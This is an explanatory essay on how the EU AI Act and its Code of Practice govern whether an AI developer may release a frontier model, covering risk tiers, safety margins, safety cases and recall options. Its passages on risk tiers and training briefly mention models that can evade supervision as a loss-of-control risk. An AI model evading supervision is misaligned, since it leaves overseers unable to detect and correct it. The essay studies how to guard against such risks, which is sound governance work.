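# When an AI Developer Must Hold Back a Model, and How Risk Is Reassessed After New Safeguards

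## What a release decision is and which rules govern it

A release decision is an AI developer's choice about whether to supply a finished model to people outside the company, to whom, and with what protections. For most software this is a commercial decision, but for the most capable general-purpose AI models it is also a safety decision. These models can write programs, answer technical questions in biology and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers test them for dangerous abilities before release and sometimes find some.

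Suppose a provider, meaning the company or other body that develops a model and supplies it on the market, has a finished model that gives a novice real help towards making a pathogen. The provider has already spent the money on training, and its customers expect the product. It can withhold the model, release it only to a few customers it has checked, or add safeguards. For example, it can train the model to refuse requests for such help, or run a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. If it adds safeguards, it must establish that the model is fit to release with them, and somebody must be able to check this.

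Rules on release decisions exist in EU law, in AI companies' own safety policies, and in restrictions that governments imposed or requested during 2026. The EU text is the most explicit, and its logic comes from product safety.

### The loop in product-safety standards

The usual reference for defining risk and safety is ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which two international standards bodies wrote for the committees that draft safety standards. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, the chance of a hazardous event, and whether anyone could avoid or limit the harm. Tolerable risk, which the guide also calls acceptable risk, is the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Safety is freedom from risk above that level, so a safe product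 still carries some risk.

The manufacturer first works out who will use the product, what it is for, and what misuse is reasonably foreseeable. It then lists the hazards at each stage of the product's life, estimates the risk from each, and compares the estimate with the tolerable level. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer reduces it and repeats the assessment. The risk that remains after reduction is called the residual risk, and the product is ready when that risk is tolerable.

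ISO 31000, a broader standard for organisations of any kind, has much the same cycle. As ISO's *Risk management* (2018) outlines it, an organisation first sets its criteria, then identifies, analyses and evaluates risks, treats them, and keeps monitoring. However, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, and it lets an organisation treat a risk by transferring it to someone else. An AI company could therefore treat a risk by buying insurance against lawsuits, without making anyone outside the company safer. Ziosi and colleagues give Guide 51 priority for frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems, because it concerns harm to people, property and the environment.

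Even when a provider knows the danger and has added a safeguard against it, the risk needs to be assessed again, because no one knows how well the safeguard works until someone measures it. Suppose a provider believes that its classifier stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, when it actually stops 90. Ten requests in every hundred then get through instead of one, so the exposure is ten times what the provider planned for.

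Guide 51 gives a reason to expect such errors. It ranks inherently safe design first among protective measures, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. Design comes first because experience has shown that even good guards "can fail or be violated", and users may ignore instructions. In AI, keeping dangerous material out of the training data is closest to safe design, a classifier is a guard, and a usage policy is information for users. Once a finished model tests as dangerous, a provider that does not want to retrain it is mostly left with guards.

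A second assessment can also catch harm that the safeguard causes. ISO/IEC warn that a measure against one risk can create a new intolerable risk. For example, a filter that blocks every question about software vulnerabilities also blocks questions from people trying to fix them.

The loop does not fit AI perfectly. It begins with a list of foreseeable uses and misuses, which is manageable for a power drill but harder for a frontier model. Ziosi and colleagues note that a model's capabilities depend on the prompts, the tools it can reach and the products around it, that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. This weakens both the first assessment and the second, because a provider will probably not test a safeguard against a scenario it never listed.

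### Article 55 and the models it covers

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law. Its Article 55 (quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*) applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's class for the most capable models. These providers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

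The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. The law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) describes the main obligations for general-purpose models as generally unchanged, and the four duties are the same in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 that appears in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

Article 55 sets no maximum acceptable level of risk, and it does not explicitly require a provider to hold a model back.

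Under the Act, a risk is systemic if it is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the harm must be able to spread at scale. Because nobody can measure this directly, the Act uses training computation as a proxy and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

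The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count the computation used to train a model. The total includes the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of any training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the provider discarded. Evaluations and red-teaming do not count. The Commission's rough threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is 10^23 floating-point operations, a hundredth as much. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the higher threshold or learning that it will. Because developers plan their computing in advance, the notification can be due before training is complete.

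A provider can contest the presumption, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the European Commission considers the case. The Commission does not accept the argument that a model poses no systemic risk because of safeguards already in place or planned. Such a model is still classed as posing systemic risk, and the safeguards count towards the provider's duty to mitigate that risk. This seems right, because otherwise a provider could avoid having to test a safeguard by claiming that it works.

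The threshold is nonetheless crude. It can miss a dangerous model that falls below it, so the Commission can also designate models individually. It can also cover too many models. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models wrote that they had assumed the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or find other ways to narrow the class. The consolidated Act of July 2026 keeps the threshold at 10^25.

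### Release, in the legal sense

Making a model available on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. The first time a provider does this is called "placing on the market". The European Commission's examples include access through an API (an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model), a download, a cloud service, a copy on a customer's own infrastructure, and a chatbot or phone app with the model inside. This applies even if the provider is based outside the EU.

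Neither the definition nor the examples set a minimum number of users. On the Commission's reading, a provider has placed its model on the EU market once it makes the model available to a single downstream company there. A small trial launch with EU customers can therefore require the same prior assessment as a full launch.

A provider that keeps its model in-house may still be subject to the rules. If it builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model normally counts as placed on the market. The exception is a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this exception does not extend to models with systemic risk. In any case, Article 55 covers risks from development as well as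 from sale.

The Act also distinguishes a model, the trained component, from a system, which is what somebody builds around it, such as a chatbot with a user interface, account checks and filters. Article 55 applies to the model, which makes a release harder to judge because many safeguards are part of the system. For example, a classifier may screen traffic on the provider's servers. If the provider also publishes the model's parameters, anyone who downloads them gets the model without the classifier, so the residual risk is different. Under the recitals of the EU's safety code, the assessment should cover, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the system architecture, the other software the model may be built into, and the computing resources available when it runs.

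The European Commission dates a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run and includes everything the same provider later does to the model, so adding safeguards does not legally create a new model either. A provider that retrains a dangerous model to refuse certain requests still has the same duties and has to show that the risk has changed.

### The Code's rule on proceeding

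The stopping rule that Article 55 lacks is in the Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, with several rounds of comment from providers and civil society. Its Safety and Security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk, and its signatories promise to go through four steps before they place such a model on the market:

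1. identify the systemic risks;
2. analyse each of them;
3. determine whether they are acceptable;
4. if they are not, add safeguards and assess again, starting from step 1.

This is the Guide 51 loop with few changes. The list of risks always includes four kinds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation. Because the second pass returns to risk identification, a provider cannot simply rerun the one test that the model failed, but it may reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

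Under Measure 4.2 of the chapter, signatories will "only proceed" with developing a model, making it available or using it if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or will foreseeably soon stop being so, the signatory must first bring them down to an acceptable level and make sure they stay there. In particular, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and again identify the risks, analyse them and determine whether they are acceptable. Before release, the signatory must also justify its decision to the AI Office in a document called the Model Report.

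In an explainer on the chapter, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) notes that providers decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable. However, they must define that level in advance, so that they cannot loosen it just before a launch.

### What "voluntary" means

A provider must comply with Article 55 whether or not it signs the Code. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for demonstrating compliance with the Act, and signing it is the simplest way to do so.

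In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The safety chapter matters only to the few with models in the systemic-risk class. xAI signed only that chapter. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI said the chapter promotes AI safety but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach".

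*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta declined to sign the Code and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to join. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, so the Code does not cover some of the best-known developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

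A company that does not sign the Code has to demonstrate compliance by what the Act calls "alternative adequate means". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the company reports its measures to the AI Office and explains how they satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's measures. The company may also receive more requests for information and for access to test its models, because the AI Office knows less about how the company works. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. It has had the power to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

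The AI Office can still find that a signatory has breached Article 55. Adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", according to one of the Code's stated objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The Act reserves a "presumption of conformity" for harmonised European standards, meaning that regulators assume a developer that follows them complies, so CSET go too far in writing that the Code offers this presumption. The European Commission describes the Code as a temporary tool until such standards exist. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

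A signatory may also withdraw from the commitment at any time. The AI Office is to review the Code at least every two years, and whenever it updates the Code, each signatory decides again whether to sign the new version.

A non-signatory, then, has not promised to follow the explicit rule on proceeding. That probably gives it less freedom than it seems to, because if it released a model whose risks it had itself judged unacceptable, it would have to explain to the AI Office how releasing the model counts as mitigating those risks.

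## Deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable

Measure 4.1 of the Code governs how a signatory decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. The signatory first writes its risk acceptance criteria, the tests for whether a risk is low enough to proceed, into its Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk. Under the chapter's text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the signatory must approve this framework at least two weeks before it places the model on the market, and no more than four weeks after it notifies the Commission that the model belongs to the systemic-risk class. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days. A signatory may revise its framework later but must record what it changed and why, so the AI Office can see if a company raised a limit shortly before a launch.

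### Risk tiers

For the four risks that the Code always includes, the criteria must be risk tiers. Each tier corresponds to a level of risk, and the signatory defines it mainly by what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without help. The signatory may also use other measures, such as risk estimates and the model's propensities (how it tends to behave). Propensities matter most for loss of control, because a model that can evade supervision is more worrying if it tends to try. For other risks, a signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

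A tier must be measurable. One example is "solves half the tasks in a named test suite", though the provider still has to explain why it set the line at half. "Gives serious help to criminals" is too vague, because two testers could disagree about whether a model does so.

A provider must define at least one tier that its model has not reached. If a new model reaches all three of a provider's tiers for cyberattack, for example, the provider has to define a fourth before it can judge the model. Without a fourth tier, a further jump in ability would not show up under its criteria or require it to do more. The provider must also outline in its framework the safeguards that each tier requires, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. Presumably this is meant to get providers to build the safeguards before they need them.

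A model's risk can still be acceptable after the model reaches a tier. For example, a provider might decide that the risk from a second-tier model is acceptable only with a classifier and strict account checks in place. The Code lets the provider set such rules, but the provider must describe how it uses the tiers and justify its belief that this keeps the risks acceptable.

### The evidence

Some of the evidence for this judgement is not specific to the model, such as records of past incidents, interviews with experts and forecasts of technical trends. Most of the effort goes into model evaluations, which range from question sets and red-teaming to studies of how much a model helps real people. The Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most of this work.

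OpenAI's recent biology tests show how varied evaluations have become. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's descriptions of several. In one, the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a given hypothesis, and OpenAI compares its answers with 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, the model has to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. OpenAI calls both tests exploratory. Neither measures the probability that anyone will come to harm, so a provider needs a further step to estimate risk from the scores.

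That step is risk modelling, in which the provider traces how a capability could lead to harm. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a criminal group that attacks small firms with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The group uses AI to collect email addresses, write the ransomware and compose convincing messages. AI reduces the time and skill each step takes, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often. A modeller can estimate how likely each step is to succeed without AI, use test scores to estimate how much the model changes that likelihood, and combine the estimates into an overall figure. Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers have done this for nine cybersecurity risks, but consider the practice young compared with risk modelling in the nuclear industry.

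The signatory must then estimate the probability and severity of the harm, in words, numbers or both. The Code's examples are a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix that pairs an unlikely event with a high impact, and one that pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. It also allows a probability distribution. One provider could therefore report "moderate" and another, with the same model, "2–5% chance of €100–500 million in damage", and both could meet the requirement for the estimate's format.

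All of this depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. Testers must be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model, and must give it tools like those it will have in use. Evaluations often fall short. Ziosi and colleagues cite tests that allowed a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than it could realistically have after release. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents 20 decisions from real laboratory work and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best agent met about 41% of the marking criteria, but one-sentence hints showed that the agents had relevant knowledge they had failed to use. Most novices could not supply a hint that depends on knowing the answer, so a score with hints may overstate the danger, though the score without them would understate what a skilled user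 could get from the model.

### The safety margin

Because tests have errors and models change, a signatory may not simply compare a score with a limit. It has to leave a safety margin, which the Code requires to be appropriate for the risk and to take account of uncertainty from three sources:

- the source of the risk, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, for example if testers failed to elicit the model's full ability, or if similar assessments have been wrong before;
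- the safeguards, for example if users get around them or switch them off.

A provider that searches early but cannot find a qualified outside evaluator must also account for the extra uncertainty of having only its own results.

Consider a hypothetical provider whose first tier for biological risk begins at 50% success on a test suite. It has decided that a model below this tier needs no special safeguards against that risk. Its new model scores 38%. On the provider's earlier models, better elicitation after the first round of tests added up to 8 percentage points. The provider also expects software tools to appear after release that could add 6. The adjusted score is therefore:

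38 + 8 + 6 = 52%

The raw score is 12 points below the tier, but the adjusted score is 2 points above it. The provider therefore has to treat the model as having reached the tier, and cannot release it without the safeguards the tier requires.

Adding the two maximum gains may be too cautious, because the model would reach 50% only if both gains were near their maximum. If each gain is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and its maximum, and the two are independent, the chance that they add up to at least 12 points is about 4%. A provider might reasonably accept that chance if the harm would be limited and it could withdraw the model. For help with a pathogen, 4% seems high, because releasing a model that belongs in the tier without the tier's safeguards is a serious mistake.

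The two gains are probably not independent. Elicitation often involves giving the model better tools, so the 8 points may already include some of the 6, which would make the sum too high. But a well-prompted model may make better use of a new tool, so the combined gain could also be larger than the sum. The 8 points come from past models, and the next model may gain more. The calculation also leaves out sampling error. If the suite has 100 independent tasks, a score of 38% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 48% from sampling error alone.

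Adding the allowances therefore seems a sensible default for the most severe risks, as long as the provider can reduce them through further testing. Suppose another month of elicitation raises the measured score to 41% and leaves room for only 2 further points. The adjusted score is then 41 + 2 + 6 = 49%, and the model passes. Providers have a reason to test well, because a large margin is partly the result of weak testing.

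The allowance for tools depends on who controls them. If the provider plans to launch the tool itself, it could leave out the 6 points for now and use an adjusted score of 46%, because the Code requires a full reassessment before the provider puts such a change on the market. It cannot leave them out if other companies will build the tools, since they will not wait for the provider's tests, or if the tool is due shortly, because a signatory has to act on risks that will foreseeably become unacceptable soon. For an open-weight model, the allowance should cover everything that users could plausibly add later, because the provider cannot take the model back.

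The Code does not prescribe addition or any other formula. The provider has to choose a method and describe its margins in the Model Report.

### Each risk and the overall risk

A signatory must judge each systemic risk separately, and then the overall risk. On the natural reading of Measure 4.1, a signatory cannot offset one risk against another. A model that greatly improves the defence of computer networks still fails if it gives unacceptable help with biological weapons. Some established approaches to risk management are more permissive. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", which lets an organisation accept an added risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere.

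The overall judgement matters even when each individual risk is acceptable. Suppose a provider accepts a 1% yearly chance of a severe incident for each of the four risks that the Code always includes. If the risks are independent, the yearly chance of at least one severe incident is about 3.9%, and accepting each 1% risk doesn't establish that 3.9% is acceptable. The risks may also reinforce each other. A model that is good at manipulation can write messages that trick an employee into letting a cyberattack through, so two capabilities that seem tolerable separately may be more dangerous together.

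There is no agreed way to decide whether a model's overall risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues found that company safety frameworks tend to treat the acceptability of each risk separately, and often include no method for combining risks. The simplest traditional method is a weighted sum, but the weights are hard to defend because a provider has to decide how to compare economic loss from a cyberattack, deaths from a pathogen, and loss of trust from manipulation. Ziosi and colleagues also consider it unresolved whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. The Code appears to settle this for signatories by requiring each risk to pass, but it offers no method for the harder case in which several risks all pass narrowly.

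A provider could list the risks that came close to their limits, examine the scenarios in which they interact, and explain why it still considers the combination acceptable, rather than pretend that a single score captures the overall risk. This would not make two providers' conclusions comparable, but it would give the AI Office specific reasoning to question.

### Who sets the limit

In other dangerous industries, the regulator usually decides how much risk is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour, and the aircraft manufacturer has to show that it meets this limit. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year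 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Under the Code, the provider chooses the limit, designs most of the tests and then decides whether it has passed. This is a clear conflict of interest, especially once a company has spent heavily on training. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to define limits on risk. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reaches a similar conclusion in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) for Britain, which has no legislation of this kind. The committee says that government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept, and it puts missing definitions of acceptable harm first in a list of ten gaps.

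Leaving the choice to providers also makes their decisions hard to compare. Ziosi and colleagues found that some companies treat reaching a capability threshold as a reason to stop a release, while others treat it as a reason to add safeguards. Companies often leave out safety margins. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave company frameworks low scores on 65 weighted criteria derived from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Because the criteria are deliberately aspirational, the scores show how far AI is from older industries, not that any company broke a rule. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes biological evaluations as difficult to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

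Two providers can use the same test and reach different results because they chose different baselines. Many developers assess marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with a baseline such as the internet, the company's previous model or a competitor's product. A company could argue that its model adds little risk because a rival has already released something similar, and the rival could say the same about its next model. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each step seems small while the total risk keeps rising. A limit on total risk would catch this increase even if every step stayed within its own limit.

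There is a case for letting providers decide first whether a model's risk is acceptable. They know their models best, and a test and pass mark fixed in law could be out of date within a year. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that since August 2026 the AI Office has also been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. However, she argues that the Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, and that providers need not disclose some of their most important decisions, such as when to stop testing, as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

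The Code requires signatories to justify their criteria, and the AI Office can challenge a poor justification. But a regulator that can only review each company's limit is in a weaker position than one that sets a common limit. If two providers defend different limits with equally plausible arguments, the Code gives the AI Office no figure for choosing between them.

### Capability as a proxy for harm

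The Code's preference for capability tiers follows industry practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine developers whose policies contain capability thresholds. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, and a developer can test them before release. But harm depends on more than the model's capabilities, including how many people want to cause it, what else they need and how well others can defend themselves. Ziosi and colleagues note that capability thresholds often neglect this context and suit some harms badly, including damage to fundamental rights.

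The best experiment on the gap between models' benchmark scores and the practical help they give is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with the safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models had been among the strongest on biology benchmarks, but only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

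High benchmark scores may still be important despite that evidence. The trial had only nine completions in total, so it could not rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate. People with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of 22 monitored steps. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% on work done entirely on a computer. The size of the effect seems to depend heavily on how much of the task is physical.

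The result may also be out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND studied the transcripts from the laboratory trial. They found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding novices back. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. A provider that set a generous tier because of the 2025 trial would have relied partly on a weakness that is smaller in newer models.

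Low scores can also understate risk, because a modest capability may do great damage if millions of people have access to it or if defenders are slow to respond. So a capability tier works best as a trigger for closer study. When a model nears the tier, the provider should check whether the capability would still lead to harm in the way it assumed when it set the tier. Uplift studies with people are probably the best single check, although they are slow and expensive.

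### Numerical limits and false precision

One response to these problems is to set a limit on risk itself, such as a maximum yearly probability of a given harm. Koessler and colleagues argue that such a limit could bring company decisions closer to what society wants, and that it makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the result. They add that it can help justify where a capability tier is placed.

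As an invented example, suppose 100 people a year seriously attempt a certain kind of attack, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The yearly chance of a successful attack is then about 1 in 1,000. A provider, or preferably a regulator, decides that a model may add at most another 1 in 1,000, so the model may at most double an attacker's chance of success. If studies suggest that models begin to exceed this limit when they score 50% on a test suite, the tier begins at 50%.

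The weakness of this calculation is that its inputs are all about equally uncertain, and their errors multiply. For example, nobody knows how many people would attempt the attack. If the true number is 300, a model that doubles each person's chance of success adds about 3 in 1,000 to the risk, three times the tolerated amount, so the tier is in the wrong place.

The main reply to those who want aviation-style limits for AI is that aviation has long records of how parts fail, while AI has almost no history of the catastrophes that matter most. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and seem more precise than they are, especially in comparisons between different kinds of risk. If a careful estimate runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, nobody can tell whether the risk is below a limit of 1 in 1,000. A strict limit may even do harm because, as Koessler and colleagues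 point out, it gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise in which companies define limits on risk, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when they decide. They say risk estimates should inform the decision but not determine it, at least until the estimates become more reliable.

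The compromise seems right. The objection about false precision is a good reason not to let a single number decide a release, but a much weaker reason to let each company choose its own limit. A regulator could require a shared test suite, set a minimum safety margin or describe intolerable harm in words, all without a precise probability. Even a company that declines to give a number accepts some level of risk when it releases a model.

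### Safety cases

The provider must explain in detail in the Model Report why the risks are acceptable, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how it reached its decision, including any part that outsiders played.

This comes close to a safety case, though the Code does not use the term. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Several safety-critical industries use them. The writer starts with a main claim and breaks it into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. For the hypothetical model above, the main claim would be that its release does not add an unacceptable risk of biological attack. The provider could support this by claiming that the model is below the tier, based on the test score, the quality of the elicitation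 and the size of the allowances. With an adjusted score of 52%, that argument fails. The provider would then have to argue that the model has reached the tier but its safeguards work, which requires different evidence.

Unlike a bare score, a safety case lets a critic see which step the conclusion depends on most. An AI Office reviewer who doubts that tools will add only 6 points can check whether the conclusion still holds if they add 10. A good safety case also makes it clear when to reopen the decision. If it assumes that no available tool adds more than 6 points, the release of one that does is a reason to reassess.

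Safety cases have been most useful for mature technologies, however, and Ziosi and colleagues question whether they suit AI, which changes quickly. No safety case can rule out a risk that its writer has not thought of, and a long, orderly document may give false confidence. The provider also writes the safety case, and has an incentive to look harder for supporting evidence than for objections. An outside evaluator who could rerun the important tests and was free to publish the results would correct some of this bias. Even then, a safety case can show only that the model meets the risk limit, and someone must separately justify where that limit is set.

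## Choosing between withholding, restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory must act if a model's risks are not acceptable, or if it can reasonably foresee that they soon will not be. The Code does not define "soon", but a signatory can sensibly interpret it by comparing the time until the problem arrives with the time a fix would take. For example, if outsiders will publish a tool that pushes the model past a limit in four weeks, and a stronger classifier takes six weeks to build, the signatory should act now.

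Warnings about a model already on the market will often come from monitoring. The chapter, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives examples of reasons to think an earlier judgement no longer holds, including access to additional tools, a material change in how people use the model, better testing methods, and a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model. A signatory may therefore have to act after a near miss involving another company's model.

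The rule covers development and use as well as release. During training, signatories run lighter tests at points fixed in advance, for example after a certain amount of computation, and move to a fuller assessment if the results warrant one. If those tests show that a half-trained model is already good at evading supervision, the signatory must not keep training it and wait until launch to address the risk.

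### What each response means for a hosted model

Most commercial models are hosted, meaning they run on servers the provider controls and customers reach them over the internet. The provider of a hosted model can change who has access at any time, so it can use any of the Code's four responses.

Withholding means nobody outside the company gets the model. It disrupts the fewest people, because no customer depends on the model yet. It is the natural choice when the provider cannot tell how large the danger is or has no safeguard that works. Someone could still steal the parameters, so the Code requires signatories to protect them until they are published or securely deleted. Signatories must plan for attackers including a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The only models exempt from this protection requirement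 are those less capable than one that anybody can already download.

Restricting means supplying the model on narrower terms. The Code's examples are changes to licences and usage restrictions, but licence terms don't stop people who ignore them. On a hosted model, the provider can also enforce limits technically, by admitting only customers it has checked, capping the number of requests or switching off a feature. This works best when the danger comes from a particular feature or group of users. For example, if a model is dangerous only when it can run code on the open internet, the provider can remove that ability and keep the rest of the service running.

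Withdrawing and recalling apply to a model that is already on the market, and their meaning is less clear. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to stop an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall applies once deployers (the organisations that use a system) have it, and means any measure that aims to return the system to the provider, take it out of service or disable it. Both definitions cover only AI systems. The Code directs signatories to withdraw or recall *models*, but its glossary defines neither word.

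Defining withdrawal as refusing new customers and recall as cutting off existing ones suits a physical product better than a hosted model. A shop can stop selling a kettle without affecting the kettles it has already sold, whereas a provider supplies a hosted model again each time it answers a request. On a strict reading, a provider that withdraws a hosted model must therefore stop serving everyone, which makes withdrawal the same as recall. A provider could also withdraw a system without withdrawing the model, by taking its own chatbot off the market while other companies still used the model through the API.

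The Code's recitals probably settle most of this choice, because signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Whatever the provider calls its response, the risk from everyone who still has access must be acceptable. Closing the model to new customers is enough if the provider knows its existing customers well and the danger comes from people it doesn't know. Doing so also gives businesses that depend on the model time to move to another one. If users are already sharing a way around the safeguards, the provider has to cut off existing access too.

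A provider can quickly disable a model on its own servers. It may have less control over a copy on a customer's infrastructure or in another company's cloud service. A provider that offers such copies should make sure beforehand that it has the contractual right and technical means to end their use. It should also know which products depend on the model, because a recall would break them. Keeping an older, safer model available as a replacement would reduce that damage.

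The Code requires these steps only "as necessary", and its recitals say that mitigation should be proportionate to the risk. A provider therefore need not recall a model if restricting it is enough, but in an emergency the provider often won't know yet whether it is. With a hosted model, it seems better to start with the broader step and narrow it as evidence comes in, because the provider can restore access in a day but cannot undo an attack. This is less clear if people rely on the model for something urgent, such as defending a hospital's network. In that case, the provider might cut off everyone except those users.

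### Limited access as a hold and as a safeguard

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a provider can respond to unacceptable risk by limiting access to the model, which gives it time to build a classifier or retrain the model. Measure 5.1 also lists limited access as a safeguard in its own right, alongside filtering outputs and training a model to refuse. Its examples are limiting API access to vetted users, expanding access gradually based on monitoring, and not publishing the parameters at first.

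A launch to a small group is usually both a hold and a release. The provider withholds the model from the general public, having not yet shown that public access would be safe, but releases it to the group, so the risk with that restriction in place must already be acceptable. A provider may not supply a model to even fifty customers for a month if it still considers the risks of doing so unacceptable.

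A model can be unacceptable for public release but acceptable for a small group, because risk depends on exposure as well as capability. The Code lists the release strategy and the number of users among the possible sources of risk, so a provider may take them into account. In an invented example, a model is good at finding software flaws, and serious attacks made with its help succeed 2% of the time. The provider's limit is 0.01 expected successful attacks a year, or one per century.

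If 10 million people have access and 1 in 100,000 attempts an attack each year, there are 100 attempts:

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 0.02 = 2 successful attacks a year

This is 200 times the limit. Now suppose the provider admits only fifty security specialists whose identity and employer it has checked. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of misusing the model or losing the account to somebody who does:

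50 × 1/1,000 × 0.02 = 0.001 successful attacks a year

That is a tenth of the limit. The example assumes a higher rate of misuse per account for the specialists than for the public, because a criminal has more reason to steal a kind of account that few people have. The model's capabilities and risk tier are the same in both cases, so the provider could release it to the fifty specialists only if its framework accepts account checks of this kind as a sufficient safeguard for that tier.

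The calculation also shows how far the provider can expand access. At the same rate of misuse, 500 users would bring the risk to the limit, with no safety margin, and 5,000 would bring it to ten times the limit. If the checks were poor and 1 account in 10 were misused each year, even 50 users would bring it to ten times the limit. The Code requires signatories to test any safeguard their judgement depends on. For an access limit, this should mean trying to obtain an account with false documents, checking whether customers share their logins, and measuring how quickly the provider notices a stolen login.

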